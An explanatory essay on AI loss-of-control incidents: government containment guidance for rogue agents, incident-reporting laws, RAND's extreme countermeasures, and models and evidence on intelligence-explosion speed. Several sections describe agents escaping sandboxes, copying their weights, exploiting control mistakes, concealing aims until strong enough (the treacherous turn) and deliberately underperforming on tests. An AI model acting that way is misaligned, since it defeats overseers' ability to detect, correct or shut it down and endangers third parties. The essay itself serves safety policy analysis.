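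A hotline is more modest and easier to agree on. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In September 2026 the United States announced that it and China would have a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could help with a rogue agent even when nobody suspects an attack. If an agent trained in California copied itself to servers in Shanghai, American officials could not switch those servers off, but they could ask Chinese officials to do so. But the Chinese officials might prefer to keep a copy of the agent and study it.

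### Treating an escape like an outbreak

Public health agencies assume that some infections will get past every precaution, so they prepare to detect them early and limit their spread. The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) likewise bases its framework for AI incidents on the premise that incidents are inevitable. It warns that an organisation that cannot see what its AI system is doing may suspend far more than it needs to. Governments without enough tests faced a similar problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they closed whole cities because they could not tell who was infected.

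The closest thing to an official outbreak plan for AI agents came on 16 October 2026. It lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. Three American agencies wrote it:

- the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards;
- the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the security of government networks;
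- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls it the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of AI agents.

A health agency needs a case definition, a rule for deciding who counts as infected. The new guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls its operator set to define its task or keep people in charge. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI of every kind. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it, so an agent obeying commands that a criminal hid in a web page does not count. The definition therefore comes close to separating rogue agents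 from misuse. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Several of the practices have close parallels in disease control.

As a precaution, operators should give an agent only the access its task requires, run it on machines that they use once and discard, and let it contact only approved network addresses. They should take particular care to block any way for it to copy its own weights. To detect an escape, they can plant "canaries", traps that reveal when an agent has gone where it should not be. The agent must not be able to alter the systems that monitor it or the records they keep.

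If an agent breaks its limits, the operator should shut it down automatically and pause similar agents. The operator should also cancel any passwords and access keys the agent obtained, remove hidden routes it could use to return, and check whether other agents took part, much as a health agency traces a patient's contacts. Before restarting, it should confirm that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. Retraining also needs care, because it could teach the model only to hide its behaviour better, making it harder to catch.

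The operator should then tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including the owners of systems it used only to reach other systems. The agencies also want companies to share details of near-misses with NIST and the NSA.

The parallel with disease has limits. Unlike a virus, an agent might try to understand its quarantine, and the agencies tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their controls frequently. Agents are also harder to isolate. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended, warned that cutting off one machine may not contain an agent that can use many connected tools and services. Responders would also have to withdraw the agent's permissions. Investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened, because the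 same AI system can behave differently in similar circumstances.

The chief operating officer of Mitiga, a computer security company, argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October guidance neglects the victims. By the officer's count, four leading AI companies disclosed roughly 30 incidents of unauthorised actions during training or testing between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party that was not training or testing an agent at the time. Mitiga sells services to companies in that position, but the criticism seems fair. The guidance is a little like an outbreak plan that covers the laboratory the virus escaped from but not the hospitals. Victims could help themselves by keeping their own records of what an agent did and storing them where it cannot alter them.

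AI also has no equivalent of WHO. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, in which companies, researchers and governments continually exchange safety knowledge, from incident reporting, in which a designated authority is formally notified. WHO does both for disease across nearly every country. The American agencies have asked for reports, but they have no authority over foreign companies and no duty to warn those companies' governments. The monitoring body that Bollinger and colleagues propose would fill part of this gap.

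### Which rules are binding

By late 2026, some governments had gone beyond issuing guidance. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on advanced AI, and the EU's AI Act applied to any company that offered its models in Europe. The table covers the main rules on reporting and handling incidents.

| Rule | Binding? | What it asks of companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Report serious incidents without undue delay, if they provide the most capable general-purpose models |
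| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (October 2026) | No | Prepare for control incidents, contain them and share the details |
| Five-country guidance on AI agents (spring 2026) | No | Introduce agents gradually, with monitoring and human oversight |
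| White House accord (September 2026) | No | Set up internal controls and outside audits |

*US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand wrote joint guidance for critical infrastructure and defence.

The laws cover fewer kinds of escape than the voluntary practices. Under California's law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Companies must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke out of its test environment, stole a password and hurt nobody could fall outside both provisions. It would clearly be a control incident under the October guidance, but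 that guidance is voluntary.

The EU comes closer to covering such a case. Companies can sign a code of practice as one way to meet their duties under the Act. It gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which explicitly includes a model copying out its own weights. That is much longer than the 24 hours governments have to notify WHO of a possible international emergency, but the escape itself triggers the requirement, even if no one has died.

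American guidance is still developing. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for adding AI to the government's existing incident plans, according to *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon's (2026) slides for the May workshop. NIST published a road map in November 2026. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main manual on responding to cyberattacks and may add a separate part on AI misuse and malfunctions. Following the revised manual would still be voluntary. The National Law Review nevertheless expects the October practices to gain influence as a benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care. A company that ignored them might then find it harder to defend itself after an accident, but this would not undo the damage the agent had caused.

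The rules in the table mostly cover what companies must do about their own systems. That is a sensible place to start, because the developer is usually the first to know about a problem and the best placed to shut the agent down. But the rules leave open what happens when the developer can no longer do so. None of them makes anyone responsible for counting the world's AI chips or creates an international team that could shut an agent down.

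### Plans for the worst case

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and companies should have comprehensive emergency protocols for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI and the consequences may be catastrophic. Such protocols must settle practical details, including who has the legal authority to order a hosting company to cut off a customer at any hour, whom officials should call at each large data centre, and how they can call without relying on a network the agent may have entered.

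RAND has also run a crisis exercise, Robot Insurgency, in which participants played senior American officials responding to deadly cyberattacks from an unknown source. The right response depended heavily on whether a foreign government, a terrorist group or AI agents were responsible. Threats might work on a government, but agents would have to be found and contained, perhaps with help from the foreign government that officials had first suspected. A plan that starts only once officials know who is responsible may therefore start too late. Gruetzemacher's framework for response and resilience relies partly on measures, such as automatic circuit-breakers, that can start sooner because they don't require anyone to identify the attacker.

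If an agent paid for its own servers, regulators would have no owner to contact or fine, so they would have to work through the companies that rented it the servers.

If an agent had spread too widely for that, the remaining options would be extreme. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines three of them, and none is attractive.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that could wreck power grids and electronics over a wide area. To reach an agent with copies on several continents, governments would have to do this over much of the world. Hospitals, water pumps and food distribution would fail along with the data centres, and very large numbers of people could die. Other nuclear powers might mistake the launches for an attack. Some computers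 would probably survive, especially in shielded buildings, and the agent would need only one of them to keep running.

Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people, but no single authority could do it. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and its designers built it to route around damage. The operators would all have to cooperate, including those in hostile countries. Banking, transport and much else would stop, and the people fighting the agent would lose many of their own communications. A copy that already had its own computers and power could keep running until the internet came back. A shutdown might slow the agent's spread for a while, but few governments would accept the disruption unless they were already sure of the danger.

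The third option is to send other AI systems after the agent. Some might find and delete its copies, while others might spread across the world's computers and use up the capacity it needs. This would leave the power grid intact and could work as fast as the agent does. But developers would have to build and test these systems before the emergency, and a program that can break into computers everywhere and resist removal is close to being a rogue agent. A system weaker than its target would probably lose, and people would need a way to stop one that was stronger.

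## The case that a fast takeoff defeats the safeguards

People who expect a fast takeoff think it would leave no time to use the existing safeguards or to build new ones. Their main reason is that an AI could work on improving itself.

### The intelligence explosion

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), by I. J. Good, describes machines that design better machines, starting with an "ultraintelligent" machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good wanted people to build one, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on doing so early. He also called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*. Good thought it more likely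 than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, so he was wrong about at least the timing.

Good did not work out how much better each new machine would be. If every improvement were half the size of the one before, the machines could keep improving forever without becoming twice as good as they were after the first improvement. The central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is how much further improvement an AI gets from using its intelligence to improve itself.

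He introduces the problem with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down. The reaction grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same k but no delayed neutrons, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

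Yudkowsky uses the example of uranium to distinguish three possible outcomes, though he does not claim that AI will behave like uranium. In a "fizzle", each improvement is so much harder than the last that progress slows to a stop. In a "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the world economy. In an "explosion", one system rewrites its own software, buys or steals more computing power, and uses the gains to improve itself again without waiting for new factories.

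Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, partly because human evolution shows no sign that each improvement in the brain took ten times as long as the last. An AI could also use its greater intelligence to speed up its search for further improvements, which evolution couldn't do. And people are probably far from the best possible design, since most of them cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. This evidence is indirect, as he partly acknowledges, because improvements that came easily through evolution may be hard for engineers. He is also very unsure how long an AI would take to reach superintelligence, and allows for anything from seconds to years.

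The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in an online debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008. Yudkowsky describes Hanson's position as roughly the combustion view, though he says Hanson has not confirmed this. On that view, no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the world's progress, and the economy eventually doubles every one to twelve months. People would have some chance to react, but perhaps not much. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow 64-fold during a six-month negotiation.

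Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) models the speed at which an AI improves as the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the AI does most of the work itself, the effort rises with its ability. An intelligence explosion then depends on whether the difficulty rises faster than the effort.

### The arithmetic of a takeoff

Work at Forethought, a research organisation, makes this more precise. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether an AI that can do all the work of AI researchers could produce an intelligence explosion through better software alone, on a fixed number of chips.

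In their simplest model, one AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, they last three months and four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the model reaches infinite progress after eight months. The dividing line between slowing and accelerating progress is when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

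A general equation covers both cases. If A is the AI's capability and t is time, then

dA/dt = kA^(1+d)

Here k sets the starting speed and is unrelated to neutrons. The exponent d describes how greater capability affects the pace of further progress. It is positive if the AI's extra research ability outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements, zero if the two balance, and negative if the difficulty is greater. Dividing both sides by A gives a proportional growth rate of kA^d. Each time A doubles, this rate is multiplied by 2^d, so the next doubling takes 2^(−d) times as long as the last.

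Suppose the first doubling takes 120 days.

| d | Length of each doubling, in days | Time for eight doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120, 85, 60, 42, 30, 21, 15, 11 | 384 days |
| 0 | 120 every time | 960 days |
| −0.5 | 120, 170, 240, 339, 480, 679, 960, 1,358 | About 12 years |

With d at 0.5, eight doublings take 384 days and make the AI 256 times as capable. The ninth doubling takes about a week. Capability doubles once in the first 120 days and five times in the last 120, so early progress gives little warning of how fast later progress will be.

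The equation then gives infinite capability on about day 410, which is impossible. Physical limits end the curve before that, because a given set of chips can do only so many calculations a second and software can use them only so efficiently. As the AI approaches these limits, d falls below zero and progress slows.

It matters a great deal for the safeguards whether this happens just above human level or far beyond it. Eth and Davidson see room for large gains. They roughly estimate that a human brain does about 10^24 calculations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI systems of early 2025 needed nearly 10^26 for training. That suggests training could become at least a hundred times more efficient. But nobody knows where the limits are, and in a discussion of a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson agreed that they are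 much more uncertain than his simulations had assumed.

Eth and Davidson describe the feedback with a different number, r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In the equation, d equals 1 − 1/r, so an r of 2 means a d of 0.5. After allowing for a fixed supply of chips, their best guess for r is between about 0.5 and 2, which puts d between −1 and 0.5. The fastest curve in the table is therefore at the top of their range, and the slowest is well inside it. They reluctantly estimate a 30 to 60 per cent chance of a software explosion if the supply of chips stays fixed and nobody deliberately prevents it.

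Even a fizzle could be very fast, because the starting speed matters as well as d. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which automated researchers have already cut the time for the first doubling to a month. With an r of 0.7, progress then slows, and the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software would still improve about 30-fold in under a year.

An improvement counts as a doubling in their model if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies of the AI would. The AI need not become twice as good at everything. An AI that had improved 256-fold would be like a research staff 256 times as large, which could probably develop many new abilities, but this doesn't establish that it could persuade a guard to open a vault.

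### Whether research has to wait for the physical world

Critics of the fast-takeoff argument often reply that research would still take time however quickly the researchers think, because someone has to run the experiments, make the chips and build the factories.

Yudkowsky compares these delays to the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor, because they could keep growth slow even when each improvement makes more than one further improvement possible. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly spend longer waiting for a telescope. But most laboratories close at night so that their staff can sleep, which suggests that they mainly lack researchers' time. He expects an AI to learn more from existing data and to work hardest on whatever was slowing it down. He concedes that building new instruments takes longer than rewriting a program, so the need for them might still prevent the fastest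 kind of takeoff.

AI research needs chips for experiments, and training a leading model can take months. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that past software advances may have depended on a growing supply of computing power, in which case progress would slow if the number of chips stayed fixed. They respond that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

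Developers could also use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75 per cent, they would fit into eight months. Davidson estimates that the need to retrain would multiply the time taken to reach superhuman AI by between one and three.

I think this is the weakest part of the case for an explosion, because it spends the same gains more than once.

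An efficiency gain that shortens a training run cannot also make the next model larger. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this tradeoff, and if r is only slightly above 1, even a small loss from it could cause progress to slow down rather than accelerate.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, point out that even if AI improving its own software did not cause an intelligence explosion, AI could still cause one by improving chip technology or automating the whole chip supply chain. These explosions would start more gradually but could eventually become very fast too. Inspectors would be more likely to notice them because they would involve new factories.

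A software explosion could happen inside an existing data centre without any new chips. If the whole 256-fold improvement were in efficiency, about 390 chips could do work that once needed 100,000. Eth and Davidson warn that rules based on computing power would quickly become outdated. They suggest monitoring companies' research progress and testing the most powerful systems used internally.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave another reason to expect a slower takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already has large effects. He therefore expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in one. This is a good argument against an AI suddenly going from obscurity to dominance, and a slower takeoff would give people some years of experience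 with powerful systems. But it would still be fast by current standards, since the world economy now takes about two decades to double.

### Five ways to defeat a safeguard

A takeoff could defeat the safeguards in at least five ways, and only some of them depend on its speed.

| What goes wrong | Does it need speed? | Does it need great capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Events outrun detection and response | Yes | No |
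| The AI overcomes each barrier | No | Yes |
| The AI finds dangerous means that are on no list | No, but speed leaves less time to update the lists | Usually |
| No small disasters come first to learn from | Yes, unless the AI avoids causing them | Enough to cause a large disaster |
| The AI conceals itself until the barriers no longer matter | No | Yes, especially at deception and planning |

### Events outrun the response

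MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would face new weapons of mass destruction and other problems in quick succession, and many of their decisions would be hard to reverse. About 31 years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the start of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a century of progress took four years, those 31 years would shrink to about 15 months. Even without a takeoff, events can move too fast for people to keep up, because automated work tends to be faster than the human work it replaces, as AI Impacts notes.

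One reply is that defenders will have AI too. An automated monitor could cut off an agent in seconds, without waiting for people to meet. Defensive AI would help most with responses carried out in software, such as revoking a password or fixing a flaw, and less with making vaccines or agreeing on a treaty.

The reply also assumes that the defenders' AI is roughly as capable as the attacker's. Suppose two projects follow the same curve, 60 days apart. With d at 0.5, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival at first and 11 times as capable by day 384. With d at −0.5, its advantage shrinks to about 1.2 times by then. So AI for defence is least reliable in the kind of takeoff where defenders would need it most. Yudkowsky expects large returns to leave one project far ahead, although the rapid progress of open-source chess programs made him take the alternative more seriously. Davidson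 and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and an explosion across the whole supply chain to spread it more widely.

The leading project could be on the defenders' side. A rogue agent hiding on a few rented chips would be at a severe disadvantage against a company with 100,000 chips and an equally capable model. Defence is harder if the rogue agent is the company's best model and still runs in the company's data centre. If the defenders used another copy to watch it, the copy might have the same unintended aim, which would be a common-cause failure. They could use an older model that they understood better, but in a fast takeoff it would soon be far less capable than the agent.

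### The AI overcomes each barrier

An AI would need great capability to get past a lock or an isolated network, whether it gained that capability slowly or quickly. An AI that took 30 years to become a superhuman fraudster could deceive a guard as well as one that took 30 days. But over 30 years, the guard's employers would see other frauds and could add new codes, checks and training. In a fast takeoff they would have little time to do this, so the AI would face barriers designed for human thieves.

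For nuclear weapons, the strongest reply is that thinking faster does not create fissile material. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and enriching enough for one bomb would take roughly 5,000 of Iran's first-generation centrifuges about a year. An AI might design a much better centrifuge, but someone would still have to build and power thousands of them. If design took 30 per cent of a weapons project's time and physical work took the rest, an AI that finished the design instantly would still need 70 per cent of the original time.

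The reply doesn't cover weapons that already exist. An agent that tricked a government into using its own warheads would not need to enrich uranium. Biology also offers less protection, because a pathogen copies itself once someone has produced the first few. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that some laboratories could deliver made-to-order proteins in 72 hours. An attacker might still need many rounds of testing to get a design to work, but each round would be far quicker than building an enrichment plant.

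### Dangerous means that are on no list

In Yudkowsky's example of an intelligence explosion, an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make biological molecules, uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machines, and uses those machines to build much better technology. Screening for known pathogens might well miss the order.

More broadly, he argues that nobody in the eleventh century could have listed the dangerous technologies of the twenty-first. An intelligent agent would look for unknown possibilities that helped it and ignore the rest, so most surprises would be in its favour. Counting uranium and plutonium would not help inspectors detect a weapon that used neither.

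Yudkowsky acknowledges the problem that this argument is almost impossible to refute, even if there are no such possibilities to find. He also denies that the argument makes a slightly superhuman AI certain to take over the world in seconds.

One of his examples has since been partly tested. He suggested that if an AI could work out the shapes of proteins by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. AlphaFold 2 largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020, and nobody has built such nanotechnology since. This is far from decisive, because AlphaFold 2 is a specialised tool and a superintelligence might go much further. But AlphaFold 2 also learned from decades of laboratory results, so even predicting protein shapes depended on a great deal of physical work.

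People can find some unlisted dangers without a superintelligence, as the RAND team's greenhouse gas scenario shows. Governments can prepare for some surprises by guarding what many weapons would need, such as laboratories, DNA synthesis and large amounts of computing power, but that would not stop an invention that needed only ordinary materials.

### No small disasters to learn from

Many safeguards were created after a failure that people survived. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme led to wider inspections, and the Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Yudkowsky thinks people will probably get only one chance to build an AI smarter than themselves that cares about what they care about.

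Even if a smaller accident came first, a fast takeoff could make its lessons out of date. If an accident happened on day 290 of the curve with d at 0.5 and investigators reported 90 days later, the leading AI would by then be about 16 times as capable as the one they had studied.

AI companies disclosed many unauthorised actions by their systems in 2026, so the strongest form of the claim, that there will be no warnings at all, is already false. A more plausible claim is that these warnings will mislead people, because an agent that gets caught may have little in common with one that can avoid detection.

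Governments sometimes act before a disaster. The United States began fitting coded locks to nuclear weapons in the 1960s, although nobody had set one off without authorization. Officials could picture what they were trying to prevent, which is harder to do with an AI more capable than any seen so far.

### The AI conceals itself

A weak AI has a reason to behave well whatever its aims, because people would correct or shut down one that misbehaved. That reason disappears once the AI is strong enough to resist them, so a long record of good behaviour is only weak evidence about what it will do later. Bostrom calls this danger the "treacherous turn".

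An AI could conceal its aims without a fast takeoff, and a slow one might even help it. An AI that hid its aims for ten years could gain access to more systems and become harder to replace. If it also deliberately did badly on tests, inspectors would underestimate its capabilities, and a gradual increase in them would look sudden when it stopped pretending.

An AI would have to start deceiving people before it was good at it. In a slow takeoff, its early attempts would probably be clumsy, and people would catch some of them. In a fast one, the clumsy stage might last only a few weeks. Developers also have ways to catch a deceptive AI that employers don't have with a dishonest employee. They can test thousands of copies in staged situations, examine the calculations inside the model, and use other AI systems to monitor it. None of these methods is certain to work against a much more capable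 system.

The barriers would fail if people came to trust the AI enough to open them. A government impressed by years of good service could connect the AI to an isolated launch system, so the AI would not need to break in. A firm rule that no AI may have launch authority would protect against this better than one with exceptions for trustworthy systems, because officials would not have to judge which systems to trust.

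## What the evidence says about the speed of takeoff

The speed of a takeoff depends largely on the exponent d, which describes how each gain in AI capability affects the pace of the next. Researchers can't observe d directly, so they try to infer it from how quickly AI systems improve and from the share of research that AI now does at the companies that build it.

### Rapid progress and accelerating progress

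The very rapid improvement in AI since 2023 is not by itself evidence that d is above zero, because the inputs to AI development have also been growing quickly. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies two- to threefold. Progress that only kept a steady pace while these inputs grew would probably slow down if they stopped growing.

Progress that speeds up because AI does the research would be evidence for an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test, which it calls self-sustaining acceleration. AI passes if it improves faster as it gets better, even with the same number of human researchers and the same computing power, which means that d is above 0 in the growth equation.

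### Two public measures

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the forecasting group AI Futures are closer to four months. Horizons that double every 89 days grow about 17-fold in a year, while those that double every four months grow eightfold.

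Horizons have clearly lengthened faster since 2024, but the measure can't separate the effect of AI researchers from that of bigger budgets. METR is also running out of long enough tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours in METR's tests, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The measure therefore became hard to interpret just as AI models were becoming useful for AI research.

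The Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch, the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has climbed steadily, at about 14 or 15 points a year.

AI-driven research is unlikely to have caused that speed-up, given the timing. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, ten months after the index sped up. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of how much AI helped engineers at that time were not conclusively above zero. As coding agents spread through the AI companies, the index kept rising at about the same rate.

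Larger inputs could explain most of that rise. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points when its training computing power grows by a factor of 2.7. They assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency, which reduces the computing power needed for a given level of capability, has the same effect. If efficiency triples each year, as one of their sources estimates, that adds about 7 points a year. The computing power used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which adds another 9 or 10. The total is slightly more than the index has gained, and more than half of it comes from bigger training runs. This check is rough because companies have published little about their training runs since 2024.

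An index built from benchmarks may also miss an acceleration if the benchmarks run out of questions that models find hard. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that evaluations meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months. A steady index is therefore moderate evidence against a large acceleration, but it could easily miss a small one.

### Evidence from inside the companies

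Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. It has published more of that evidence than most AI companies, although it has a commercial interest in showing that its models are useful.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its Claude models lead, under high-level human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models as raters, so a model that overrated its own work would inflate the estimate.

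Even an accurate rating would measure how much work AI leads, rather than how fast the whole company advances. Suppose the index covered a fixed list of tasks and AI did its 26 per cent instantly. The remaining 74 per cent would take as long as before, so the company would finish everything about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90 per cent instantly, the company would finish ten times as fast. Automation could therefore cover many tasks with little effect on the pace of progress, and automating the last few could then increase that pace enormously.

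The evidence from code is similar. Anthropic says its engineers were each merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But more code does not mean proportionally more progress, partly because people have to check it. The technology news site The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Surveys ask researchers how much more they get done with AI. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's figure is very likely too high. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report, METR also warns that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. METR thinks Anthropic's argument missed the possibility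 that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it.

METR has also tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a volunteer competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1 per cent improvement. It then gave six AI models the already highly optimised program and up to $10,000 each to improve it. AI agents have made only small contributions so far. One small training problem can't represent all AI research, but this one should suit AI agents unusually well, because training speed is the only measure of success.

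AI does better on some other research tasks. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Computing power is scarce, so this growth suggests that OpenAI expects AI researchers to be useful, but it is weaker evidence of what they have achieved.

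### Whether AI is already building AI

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on these developments in July 2025. It reported that some observers saw AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

By September 2026, leaders at the top AI companies were making bolder claims. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also said that AI is beginning to build AI.

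Some of the evidence from the same month is less dramatic. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on its tests of the model, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Progress could still have sped up by a smaller amount, such as 50 per cent. The technology writer Ramez Naam asked in an essay where the intelligence explosion was, and argued that OpenAI's models had barely improved at the company's real research tasks.

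Part of the dispute is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR (2026), in a note on the Cunningham paper, points out that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for AI that improves itself without people. Amodei is clearly right in the weakest sense, because AI now writes most of the code at his company. This does not mean that d is above zero, because each improvement can help to produce the next one and still help less than the last.

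### An estimate of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how strong the feedback is. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort;
- how much each point on the Epoch index adds to research effort;
- how many points a given gain in algorithmic efficiency adds to the index.

If the product is more than 1, the acceleration sustains itself. They take the first quantity to be 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last quantity is 6.5 points, so the product exceeds 1 only if each index point raises research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

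To see whether recent models come close to self-sustaining feedback, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. If AI gave researchers no help at the time of the earlier model and made them four times as productive by the time of the later one, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be strengthening.

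The same numbers give a rough value for d. If twice the research effort produces discoveries twice as fast, then

d = 6.5u − e/a

Here u is the growth in research effort per index point, e is the yearly growth in research effort, and a is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, all measured in natural logarithms. The first term represents AI's contribution to AI research, and the second represents diminishing returns. If productivity rises fourfold over 16 points, u is 0.087 and d is about −0.4.

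This result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a February 2026 estimate that it grows tenfold. The table shows d for each estimate, assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Gain in researchers' productivity over 16 index points | d if efficiency triples each year | d if efficiency grows tenfold each year |
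|---|---|---|
| 4 times | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 times | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| 1.4 times | −0.9 | −0.3 |

Only one combination gives a positive d, and it uses a productivity figure that is probably too high. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now that companies run so many AI agents, which would lower d further. So d is more likely to be negative for the period as a whole.

However, the average may hide a recent increase. If AI doubled researchers' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, the average would still be 9 per cent a point, but the recent rate would be about 19 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to keep rising. METR calls the whole calibration very loose and says that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

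### After full automation

The case for a fast takeoff depends mostly on what happens once AI does nearly all the research, so today's value of d is only part of the evidence. If doubling AI's efficiency doubled the whole research workforce, the first term in the formula would become 1. With efficiency and research effort both tripling each year, d would then rise from −0.4 to 0, the threshold between slowing and accelerating progress.

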